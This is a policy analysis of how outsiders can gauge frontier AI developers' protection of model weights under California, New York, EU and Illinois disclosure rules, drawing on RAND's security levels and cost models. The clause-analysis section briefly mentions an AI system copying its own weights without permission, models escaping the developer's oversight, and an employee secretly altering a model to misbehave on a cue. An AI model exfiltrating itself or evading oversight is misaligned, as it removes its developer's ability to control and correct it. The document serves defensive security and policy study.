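# Measuring the security of frontier AI labs from outside through disclosure laws

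## Background: the assets, the firms and the laws

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois adopted rules requiring these companies to disclose how they manage the most serious risks of their models, and some of those disclosures concern cybersecurity. Journalists, researchers and most government agencies cannot enter a developer's data centre and test its defences, so they learn about those defences mainly from what the company files or publishes.

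### Model weights and who would want them

A modern AI model takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and predicts what should follow. The multipliers are the model's weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. California's law similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation).

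Nearly all the expense lies in finding the right numbers. The American state laws apply to models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that much work, and 20,000 such chips running at full speed would need two months. The finished product, by contrast, is a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever copies the file can run the model on far fewer chips than its training took, and can retrain it to remove the refusals that its developer built in. The developer has no way to call the copy back. Nor does the original disappear, so a theft can go unnoticed. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For those "open-weight" models there is nothing left to steal.)

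A foreign government can save money by copying a model, because it gets the result of a rival's chips, data and engineering without paying for them. This matters most to a government that cannot freely buy the chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tighter controls make a finished model more valuable to the country they target. A government might also want to search the weights for weaknesses, or to use the model for purposes its developer forbids, such as breaking into other countries' networks.

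The value of stolen weights is limited because the thief still needs some chips to run the model, the copy falls behind as soon as the developer trains a better one, and the file does not contain the know-how for building its successor. But intelligence services do take an interest in the industry. Lau and colleagues also recount a *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a Singapore data-centre company, who was close to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. That case concerned chips, not weights, and outsiders cannot check the officials' conclusion. It does illustrate how a state-backed attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a group working for one, differs from a criminal gang in having the time and money to work through people as well as networks. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore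 grades the protection of weights by the class of attacker it should stop.

A developer deciding how much to spend on defending against such an attacker will count its own potential losses, chiefly its lead over competitors and some revenue. Much of the harm would fall on other people, such as victims of a cyberattack that uses the stolen model, and the developer does not pay for that harm unless a court makes it. Because of this externality, a company can spend an amount that is sensible from its own point of view but much less than the public would want.

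The state laws focus on these outside losses. California and New York define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. New York's act adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage, so a theft that cut billions of dollars from a developer's market value would not meet the definition on that ground alone.

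### The four instruments

| Instrument | Who it covers | Size threshold | Supervising body | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heavier duties on large frontier developers | More than 10^26 training operations; for large developers, also over $500 million in revenue the year before | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); the Attorney General brings penalty cases | 1 January 2026 |
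| New York RAISE Act, as replaced by chapter 96 of 2026 | The same two classes, for models that they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Same as California | An office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS); the Attorney General brings penalty cases | 1 January 2027 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with Article 55 of the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" on the EU market; the Code itself commits only its signatories | The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
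| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same as California | State authorities, with outside auditors | Main duties in 2028 |

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show this by other means. Meta declined to sign in the summer of 2025, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and does not depend on revenue, so it can apply to companies that the state laws do not cover.

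Some details of the American thresholds affect which companies outsiders can read about. The count of 10^26 operations includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run of that size, before any model exists. The revenue threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, including that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A frontier developer below the $500 million threshold must still report certain incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers must publish a full account of their risk management.

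The state laws would require very little of a young company that raised several billion dollars from investors and trained a model past the threshold but earned almost nothing. Its weights would be worth stealing, and its security team might be only months old. A bill now before Congress would treat such a company differently because it ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, according to a release from the office of one of its sponsors, Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

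Outsiders cannot always tell which developers are covered, because developers do not have to announce how much computation a training run used. Under the bill that replaced the RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years. The office in DFS must publish a list of the developers that have filed. California keeps no such list, but from 2027 its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

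Of the two state supervisors, only DFS usually regulates companies. It supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017. Cal OES coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to pay the DFS office's running costs in proportional shares, and it allows the office to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small amounts for companies of this size.

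### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take specified precautions before training a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also appointed a group of academic experts to advise on what to do next.

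Their final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, appeared in June 2025. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, it did not endorse a particular bill but set out a blueprint for regulation. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on companies to disclose what they know, because they know far more about their models than officials do, and makes sure that others can check those disclosures through outside assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

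Wiener took up the approach within weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July that he had amended SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to add transparency requirements for frontier developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The act's findings cite the California Report and justify making a voluntary practice a legal duty on the grounds that major developers already published safety frameworks, but some did not report consistently or sufficiently. Despite Newsom's earlier objection about size, SB 53 also applies only to models above a computing threshold, though its findings acknowledge that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

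New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. A 2026 law repealed that article before it took effect and replaced it with disclosure rules that contain no release ban and follow California's SB 53 closely, often word for word. Illinois then adopted SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats these laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The similarity helps outsiders because a company can write one document for several states and readers can compare companies under the same headings. However, any weakness in California's wording is likely to appear in New York's law as well.

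### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could end the state duties at any time, because a federal statute overrides conflicting state law (preemption). As of 2 December 2026 it has not done so.

Congress came closest to blocking state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the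 US consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal regulatory schemes would override conflicting state AI laws.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has contested each of these steps. He argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law without Congress (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). His argument about the executive order is strong, because such an order instructs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's theory.

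Federal pressure has worked without one, though. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same thresholds as SB 53 and a similar duty to publish a safety plan. The White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California and New York have kept their laws.

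H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, could displace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, whose frontier provisions closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to give the federal government risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In return, as Broadband Breakfast describes section 9(b), states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws cover. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also uses the word "new", which leaves room to argue that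 existing laws would survive, although the sponsors' stated aim of a single national standard suggests otherwise. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she released an outline that would make section 9(b) a floor, keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal act and overriding weaker ones. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If Congress adopted a floor, the disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably continue wherever they go further than the federal ones, but the outline leaves room for dispute over which rule is more protective.

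The state acts already allow for federal rules in one area, incident reporting. Cal OES and the DFS office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then satisfy the state duty by meeting the federal standard. In New York the developer must also send the office copies of its federal reports, which California's act does not require.

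Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel in Washington on 1 December, where neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

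## What the security gap is and what an outsider would need to measure it

The security gap is the difference between a developer's actual security and the security it would need against a specific class of attacker. The definition has to name the attacker because a company can be well defended against criminals but vulnerable to an intelligence service. To measure the gap from a developer's disclosures, an outsider needs something to compare them with.

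### Three ways to count the gap

An outsider can measure the security gap by spending, protective measures or the risk of theft. The spending gap is the extra money the developer would have to spend on security to get the protection it needs. The control gap is the set of protective measures, or controls, that the developer needs but lacks. The outcome gap is the difference between an attacker's chance of stealing the model weights today and its chance if the developer had the protection it needs. If a foreign intelligence service would have a 20% chance of success today and a 1% chance against the needed protection, the outcome gap is 19 percentage points.

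The outcome gap bears most directly on harm, but nobody can observe it. Spending and security measures are easier to count, but both can mislead when used in its place.

Suppose a thief can reach the model weights by breaking in over the network, tampering with a supplier's software or bribing an employee. The developer has spent heavily on securing its networks and suppliers, and each of those routes now works 1 percent of the time. It has done little about its staff, and bribery works 15 percent of the time. A thief who tries all three succeeds about 17 percent of the time. Halving the chances of both the network and supplier attacks would lower the total only to about 16 percent, while halving the chance of bribery would lower it to about 9 percent.

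Real attacks follow the same pattern. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the report that set out RAND's scale, identified 38 routes to a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to extortion and armed break-ins. It concluded that in most cases vulnerability to just one of these routes can compromise a company's security. One of its cases is LastPass, a maker of password-storage software. The attackers began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the program's maker had fixed it.

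A developer can also improve its security measures without a larger budget. Letting fewer employees access the model weights, for example, narrows the control gap and costs little money, though it may slow research. Even strong measures can fail to stop an attack. Attackers planted spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, which RAND counts among the firms that strongly prioritise security.

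The outcome gap can widen even if the company's defenses stay the same. A new model may be so capable that a foreign government makes its developer a top target, or attackers may acquire better tools. Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models themselves will strengthen attackers with fewer resources than states.

### RAND's five levels

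To count the security measures a lab is missing, an outsider needs a list of measures. RAND's researchers built theirs from the technical literature and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another that matters more to it. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection that should stop the class of attack with the same number.

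| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy; guarded data centres; outside security reviews; qualified staff available at all times |
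| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by more than one person; a programme against insider threats; attack exercises by an elite outside team; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence services, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies; four independent layers |
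| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equivalent to that of Top Secret material; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The state-backed attackers who matter for frontier AI fall into OC4 and OC5, so the relevant standard for a developer is SL4 or SL5.

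For RAND's security levels, experts scored each of the 38 routes from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each class of attacker, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with only common protections. RAND then introduced measures against each route at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to guard against them.

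SL4 changes how a developer works more than the lower levels do. From that level on, RAND calls for hardware protection at critical points instead of relying on software alone. One such measure caps how fast data can leave the storage system. At 10 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than three years to leave, whatever passwords the thief holds. Some of the experts thought this cap extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They agreed much more on confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model runs, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

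The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. On the top two levels, some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the lists as rough benchmarks, not as a certification standard. An outsider can therefore measure the control gap fairly well for defenses against criminals, but only loosely for defenses against states.

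Counting measures as a percentage would make matters worse because, according to RAND, extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A developer with nine-tenths of the SL4 measures has not necessarily closed nine-tenths of the gap, since the missing tenth may include a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected machine. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for the highest security level, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That practice falls short of SL2, whatever other measures the company has installed.

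### Work on the highest level, and on secrets other than weights

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. They did not think a developer could use products already on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. They estimated that developing and installing the missing measures might take five years, and they expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

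Work on those measures has begun. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues issued the first revision of a standard for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The project's web copy, updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten families and gives 2028 or 2029 as the target date. The standard adapts NIST SP 800-53, a general US government catalogue in which Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) counted some 1,000 controls for *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. The first revision concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead. More than 50 participants are involved, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (SL5 Task Force).

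If RAND's estimate holds, every developer has a control gap against SL5 in 2026, so finding one does not help an outsider tell developers apart. For the next few years, it is more useful to ask whether a company has started on the slow items, such as designing new data centres, because a developer that has not started by now will probably miss the 2029 date.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attacker classes to the methods and know-how behind better models. Between 2012 and 2023, improved methods roughly halved the computing needed to reach a given performance every eight months, so this knowledge is valuable. It is also harder to guard than a file, since it sits in documents, chat messages and people's heads. The report defines five "insight security levels" alongside the 2024 levels for weights, which it renames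 WSL1 to WSL5. A developer could reasonably aim at the fourth level for its weights and the second for its methods, so an outsider who reads that a company has reached "level 3" needs to know which asset the claim concerns.

### Why a company stops spending too early

RAND's scale describes protection but not its cost. The usual starting point for the spending gap is the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the model, a company starts with a vulnerability v, the probability that an attack would succeed if the company did nothing more. Spending an amount z on protection lowers that probability to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before.

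The company's expected loss is S multiplied by L. Here L is the damage that a theft would do to the company, multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The company chooses the z that makes S(z, v) × L + z, its expected loss plus its spending, as small as possible. That point comes where

−S_z × L = 1,

with S_z standing for the change in the probability of a breach per extra dollar. In words, the company stops when the last dollar saves one dollar of its own expected loss.

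The numbers in the following example are invented. Assume that someone is certain to try to steal the model and that the probability of success is 0.2/(1 + 0.04z), with z in millions of dollars. Without extra spending the thief succeeds one time in five. The first $25 million halves that chance to 10 percent, and halving it again takes another $50 million. With this curve, the stopping rule becomes

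z = (√(0.2 × 0.04 × L) − 1)/0.04,

with L also in millions. A theft would cost the company itself $5 billion in lost business. It would cost everyone together, including the victims of whatever the thief does with the model, $50 billion.

| | Counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Best spending | $133 million | $475 million |
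| Chance of theft at that spending | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Company's expected loss | $158 million | $50 million |
| Everyone's expected loss | $1,581 million | $500 million |

The spending gap is about $342 million and the outcome gap about 2.2 percentage points. The company has no financial reason to spend more than $133 million, although the next million would cut the total expected loss by nearly $10 million. Spending $475 million would cost it another $342 million and reduce its own expected loss by $108 million, while the total expected loss would fall by about $1.1 billion. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) describes the same externality for private companies in general.

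The size of the gap depends heavily on how much protection a dollar buys, which α measures. In this family of curves, the gap equals √(v/α) × (√L for everyone − √L for the company), with α set here to 0.04. If α were 0.01, the gap would double to $684 million, so an outsider who knew both losses exactly but not α could still be wrong by a factor of two.

Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of curves, the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing more. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, repeats the result. This limit is based on the company's own costs and losses, and both answers in the example are well below it ($133 million is 13 percent of the company's $1 billion expected loss). A developer that cited the 37 percent figure to defend its budget would be addressing only its shareholders'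 interests.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for this problem. They exclude national or public assets and any loss that could be catastrophic, because people will pay more than the average cost of a catastrophe to avoid it. By that reasoning, $475 million would be too low. But the model can also justify spending less. In one of its families of curves, protecting something extremely vulnerable is so expensive that the best extra spending is zero. For one set of values, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending made sense only when the vulnerability was between about 0.1 and 0.7. By the same logic, a developer convinced that a top intelligence service would get in regardless could decide to spend nothing on stopping it, and some of RAND's experts come close to sharing that belief. A small budget may therefore reflect a belief that more spending wouldn't help rather than carelessness,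 and an outsider would want to know whether the developer holds that belief and on what evidence.

Spending on weight security also comes in large steps, such as building a separate network or rebuilding a data centre, while the model assumes a smooth curve. The model includes no way for the company to reduce the number of attempts. If half of the original 20 percent risk of theft came from insiders, and the company spent its whole $475 million budget on network defences, the remaining risk would be 10.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

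### From the sum to five indicators

To repeat the calculation for a real developer, an outsider would have to know:

- how much the developer spends now on protecting its weights;
- how likely a theft would be without further spending, and by which attacker;
- how fast that likelihood falls as spending rises;
- how likely it is that such an attacker tries;
- what a theft would cost the developer, and what it would cost everyone.

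Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probabilities of an attack and of its success, and that estimating very large losses is also problematic. But the losses do not depend on the developer's defences, so an outsider can roughly estimate the company's loss from its revenue and the public's loss from tests of what the model can do. Judging the attacker's interest is a job for intelligence agencies. The developer holds most of the remaining information, and five indicators would cover it.

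Spending and staff enter the sum directly as the present value of z. Staff are included because RAND's levels require people as well as equipment. At SL2 qualified staff must always be available, at SL3 the team needs experience with state-backed groups, and at SL4 it should be able to discover unknown software flaws itself. The figure has to cover the protection of weights specifically, because a company-wide security budget also pays for fraud prevention and customer accounts.

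No real figure is available to check the example's $133 million against. RAND's chapters on attack routes and security levels give no developer's security budget. Attackers' spending is somewhat better documented. RAND reports that the US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training, and that estimates for North Korea run from $400 million to $800 million. But these sums pay for many operations, and a state that already owns the tools can use them on one more company at little extra cost. Comparing the sums with one developer's budget would therefore tell an outsider little about whether an attack would succeed.

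The next indicator is the attacker that the developer defends against, because vulnerability can only be estimated for a particular attacker. The 20 percent in the example could be the chance that a criminal gang steals the weights, while the same company might at the same time face a 90 percent chance of losing them to an intelligence service. Without this indicator, an honest report that "our security is adequate" could refer to almost any level on RAND's scale.

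Knowing which measures a company has in place shows the control gap directly. It also helps with estimating the curve, since a company that already has the cheap and effective protections will get less from its next dollar. Outsiders currently know little about these measures. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3, but it doesn't explain how that estimate was reached and deserves little weight. This estimate is separate from the levels that firms claim for themselves.

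Independent tests can show whether a developer's security measures work, which a list of those measures cannot. RAND includes such tests in its scale, with outside reviews starting at SL2, attack exercises by an elite outside team starting at SL3, and deliberate attempts to smuggle out the weights at SL4. A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards also lists verification separately from the requirements. A good test comes closer than anything else to observing the outcome gap, but its result depends on the testers' time, money and access. For example, if a team fails to steal the weights in two weeks, a state intelligence service might still succeed in two years.

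Breaches and near misses are the only indicator of what real attackers did, but successful thefts are too rare to measure much. At the 3.2 percent yearly chance in the example, a developer has an 85 percent chance of going five years without a theft, compared with 95 percent at a yearly chance of 1 percent. Five years without a theft therefore do little to distinguish the underspending company from the one that spends what the public would want. The record is even less informative because, as RAND notes, most advanced intruders remain inside a network for years before anyone notices. Near misses are more informative than thefts because they are more common. For example, if an intruder used a stolen password to enter an office network and had only one barrier left before the weights, the incident would reveal something about the barriers that failed.

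### What could safely be public

Some of this information would help a thief. For this reason, Ee and colleagues recommend that people who compile databases of attack techniques against AI consider restricting public access. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 list includes treating the details of the weight-protection system as sensitive. A developer that cites the need for secrecy to explain why it discloses little can therefore be partly right.

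Total spending and headcount would help an attacker very little. A breakdown by function might help an attacker more, since it could reveal, for example, that a company has two people watching its suppliers. Publishing the totals with a short description of what they cover would let outsiders follow the trend from year to year and compare developers of similar size.

Disclosing which class of attacker a company can withstand is more sensitive. A company that admits it cannot stop a top state intelligence service gives that service some information, but RAND said in 2024 that no one could stop such a service with an internet-connected system, and a serious service will do its own reconnaissance. A ranking of developers would be more dangerous because it would show which one is easiest to attack. Publishing only the class of attacker, not a score, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

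A developer can disclose the types of security measures it uses more safely than their details. RAND has already published its lists of measures for every security level, so a statement that a company requires two people to approve access to the weights reveals little. The names of its vendors, the layout of its network and the list of measures it has not yet installed would reveal a good deal. That last list is the control gap itself, so the public could see a developer's general level, but a regulator or auditor under a duty of confidence would have to see the items behind it.

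Test results and incidents become less dangerous to publish over time. A developer could publish who tested its systems, how much time and access they had, and whether they reached the weights, but withhold the flaws they found until it has fixed them. The same delay would work for near misses. The delay cannot be indefinite, because learning of a weakness three years later doesn't help an outsider judge the company's current security.

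## The duty to publish security practices in California and New York

Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. New York will impose the same duty from January 2027. Each act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the security of model weights. How much an outsider can learn from that part of the framework depends largely on a few words in each act.

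### What the two clauses require

Both clauses concern cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each listed subject. Under New York's act, in the State Senate's text, it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Describing an approach can mean stating principles, for example that staff get no more access than their work requires. Describing how the developer handles a subject should involve what its staff and systems actually do. But neither legislature defined these words, so nobody will know how much detail is enough until a court or regulator decides.

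The word "modification" extends the clause beyond theft to sabotage, such as an employee secretly altering a model so that it misbehaves on a certain cue. "Internal or external parties" covers staff and contractors as well as outside hackers. The clause fits poorly when an AI system copies its own weights without permission, because a model is not obviously a "party". However, both acts have a separate heading for models that get around the developer's oversight during internal use.

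The clause covers changing or moving model weights but does not mention access, so it may not cover an intruder who runs an unreleased model on the developer's own servers. Because both acts use "unauthorized access" when they define a critical safety incident, a lawyer could argue that the legislatures left it out of this clause deliberately. In practice, most measures against copying weights also hinder access.

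Neither clause requires a developer to publish:

- what it spends on security;
- how many people work on it;
- which level it has reached on RAND's scale or any other;
- which class of attacker it is preparing for;
- what happened when someone tested its defences.

A developer that keeps its weights on an isolated network that 40 people can reach, and one that lets 900 people reach them from ordinary office computers, could both truthfully write that they limit access to staff who need it, encrypt the weights and monitor for unusual activity. That description would probably meet California's requirement and might meet New York's, but a reader couldn't tell from it which company's weights would be easier for an intelligence service to steal.

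The acts also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every export of weights, it breaks the law when one engineer exports them alone. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", the same export may not be a violation. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, advises companies to match their public commitments to their actual practices, assign someone to each commitment, and keep evidence. Lawyers who follow that advice will want companies to make fewer and weaker commitments.

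The California and New York acts both forbid materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, or about its management of catastrophic risk in general. The second ban should cover a claim about weight security in a blog post or an interview, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk. An outsider can therefore trust a specific statement such as "an outside team attacks our weight storage every year" more than the same sentence in a company brochure from 2023, before either act existed. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and neither requires a company to say anything precise.

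### "We follow industry standards"

A developer might include only one sentence on security in its framework, saying that it protects its weights in line with industry standards. This would almost certainly be too little in New York because it gives no detail, but in California the developer could claim that it had described its approach.

The claim that one sentence about standards satisfies the security heading is weak, because another heading in both acts already requires the developer to cover how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. If the same sentence satisfied both headings, the security heading would add nothing, and courts generally avoid reading a statute so that part of it has no effect. California's legislature also declared in its findings that it wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting.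 Findings do not impose duties, but a court may use them to interpret an unclear duty.

A slightly longer statement would be much harder to challenge. The developer could name the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue and add a sentence each on access, encryption and monitoring. But organisations choose which of the catalogue's many controls to apply, so without the selection a reader cannot tell whether the company has the basic ones or those that would hinder an intelligence service. RAND's lists would be more informative because each corresponds to a class of attacker, but neither state's law refers to them.

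### Models already on sale

Most leading models are available only through an app or a programming interface, so customers can use them without receiving the weights. Neither act makes clear whether the weights of such a model still count as "unreleased".

On a narrow reading, a model's weights stop being unreleased on the day the model launches. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes New York's clause as covering the weights of models that have not yet launched. The transparency report gives this reading some support, because a developer must state the model's "release date" in it. There, release plainly means putting the model on the market, whether or not anyone can download it.

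The broader reading, under which weights are "unreleased" until the developer makes them public, is better. The word describes the weights, and a company that sells answers from a model has not released the model's weights. The narrow reading would also end the duty when the risk of theft may be growing, since a model in commercial service runs on many more machines than one still being tested. The definition of catastrophic risk supports the broader reading too, because it includes risks from a developer's "storage" and "deployment" of a model. The legislatures could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "weights that the developer has not made public".

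The difference may not show in the published text, because a developer that uses the same systems for all its weights will write one description. It would matter if a company relaxed its controls after launching a model, because on the narrow reading, a framework that covered only the period before launch would be complete.

Security is even harder to judge from outside when a developer lets a cloud company keep a nonpublic copy of the weights and sell access to the model. If the framework describes only the developer's own buildings and staff, a reader learns nothing about security at the cloud company, where a thief could steal the same weights. Neither act specifically requires the developer to describe its partners' security.

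For open-weight models the clause matters only until the developer publishes the weights.

### Methods, training code and smaller models

The clause does not cover the methods a rival would need to build its own model. Both acts define a model weight as a numerical parameter, which excludes training code, research notes and unpublished discoveries. RAND has a separate security scale for these secrets. A developer could describe in detail how it guards its weights without disclosing whether its researchers discuss new training methods in a chat system open to the whole company.

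The other headings do not fill this gap, because they all concern catastrophic risk, which both states tie to what a frontier model does in a single incident. A government that stole a method and spent two years using it to build its own model might eventually cause such an incident, but the link to the original developer's security would be remote.

On a literal reading, the computing threshold also excludes weights saved early in training. If a run will use 5 × 10^26 operations in total, for example, a copy of the model saved during the first fifth has not yet passed 10^26. The exclusion probably does little harm, since an early copy is much less capable than the finished model.

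Distilled models are more important. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers to approach its ability at a much lower cost. New York's first bill expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model. The 2026 act instead uses California's definition, and a new small model trained from scratch on a large one's answers may fall below that definition's threshold. Such a model would also suit a thief with few chips, because it needs less computing power to run.

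### A developer that lowers its target

Suppose a developer's framework promises to protect its next model against state-backed groups. A year later, the company finds the work too slow and narrows the promise to cover only criminals. Both acts require it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If the change took effect on 1 June, the public might not learn of it until 1 July.

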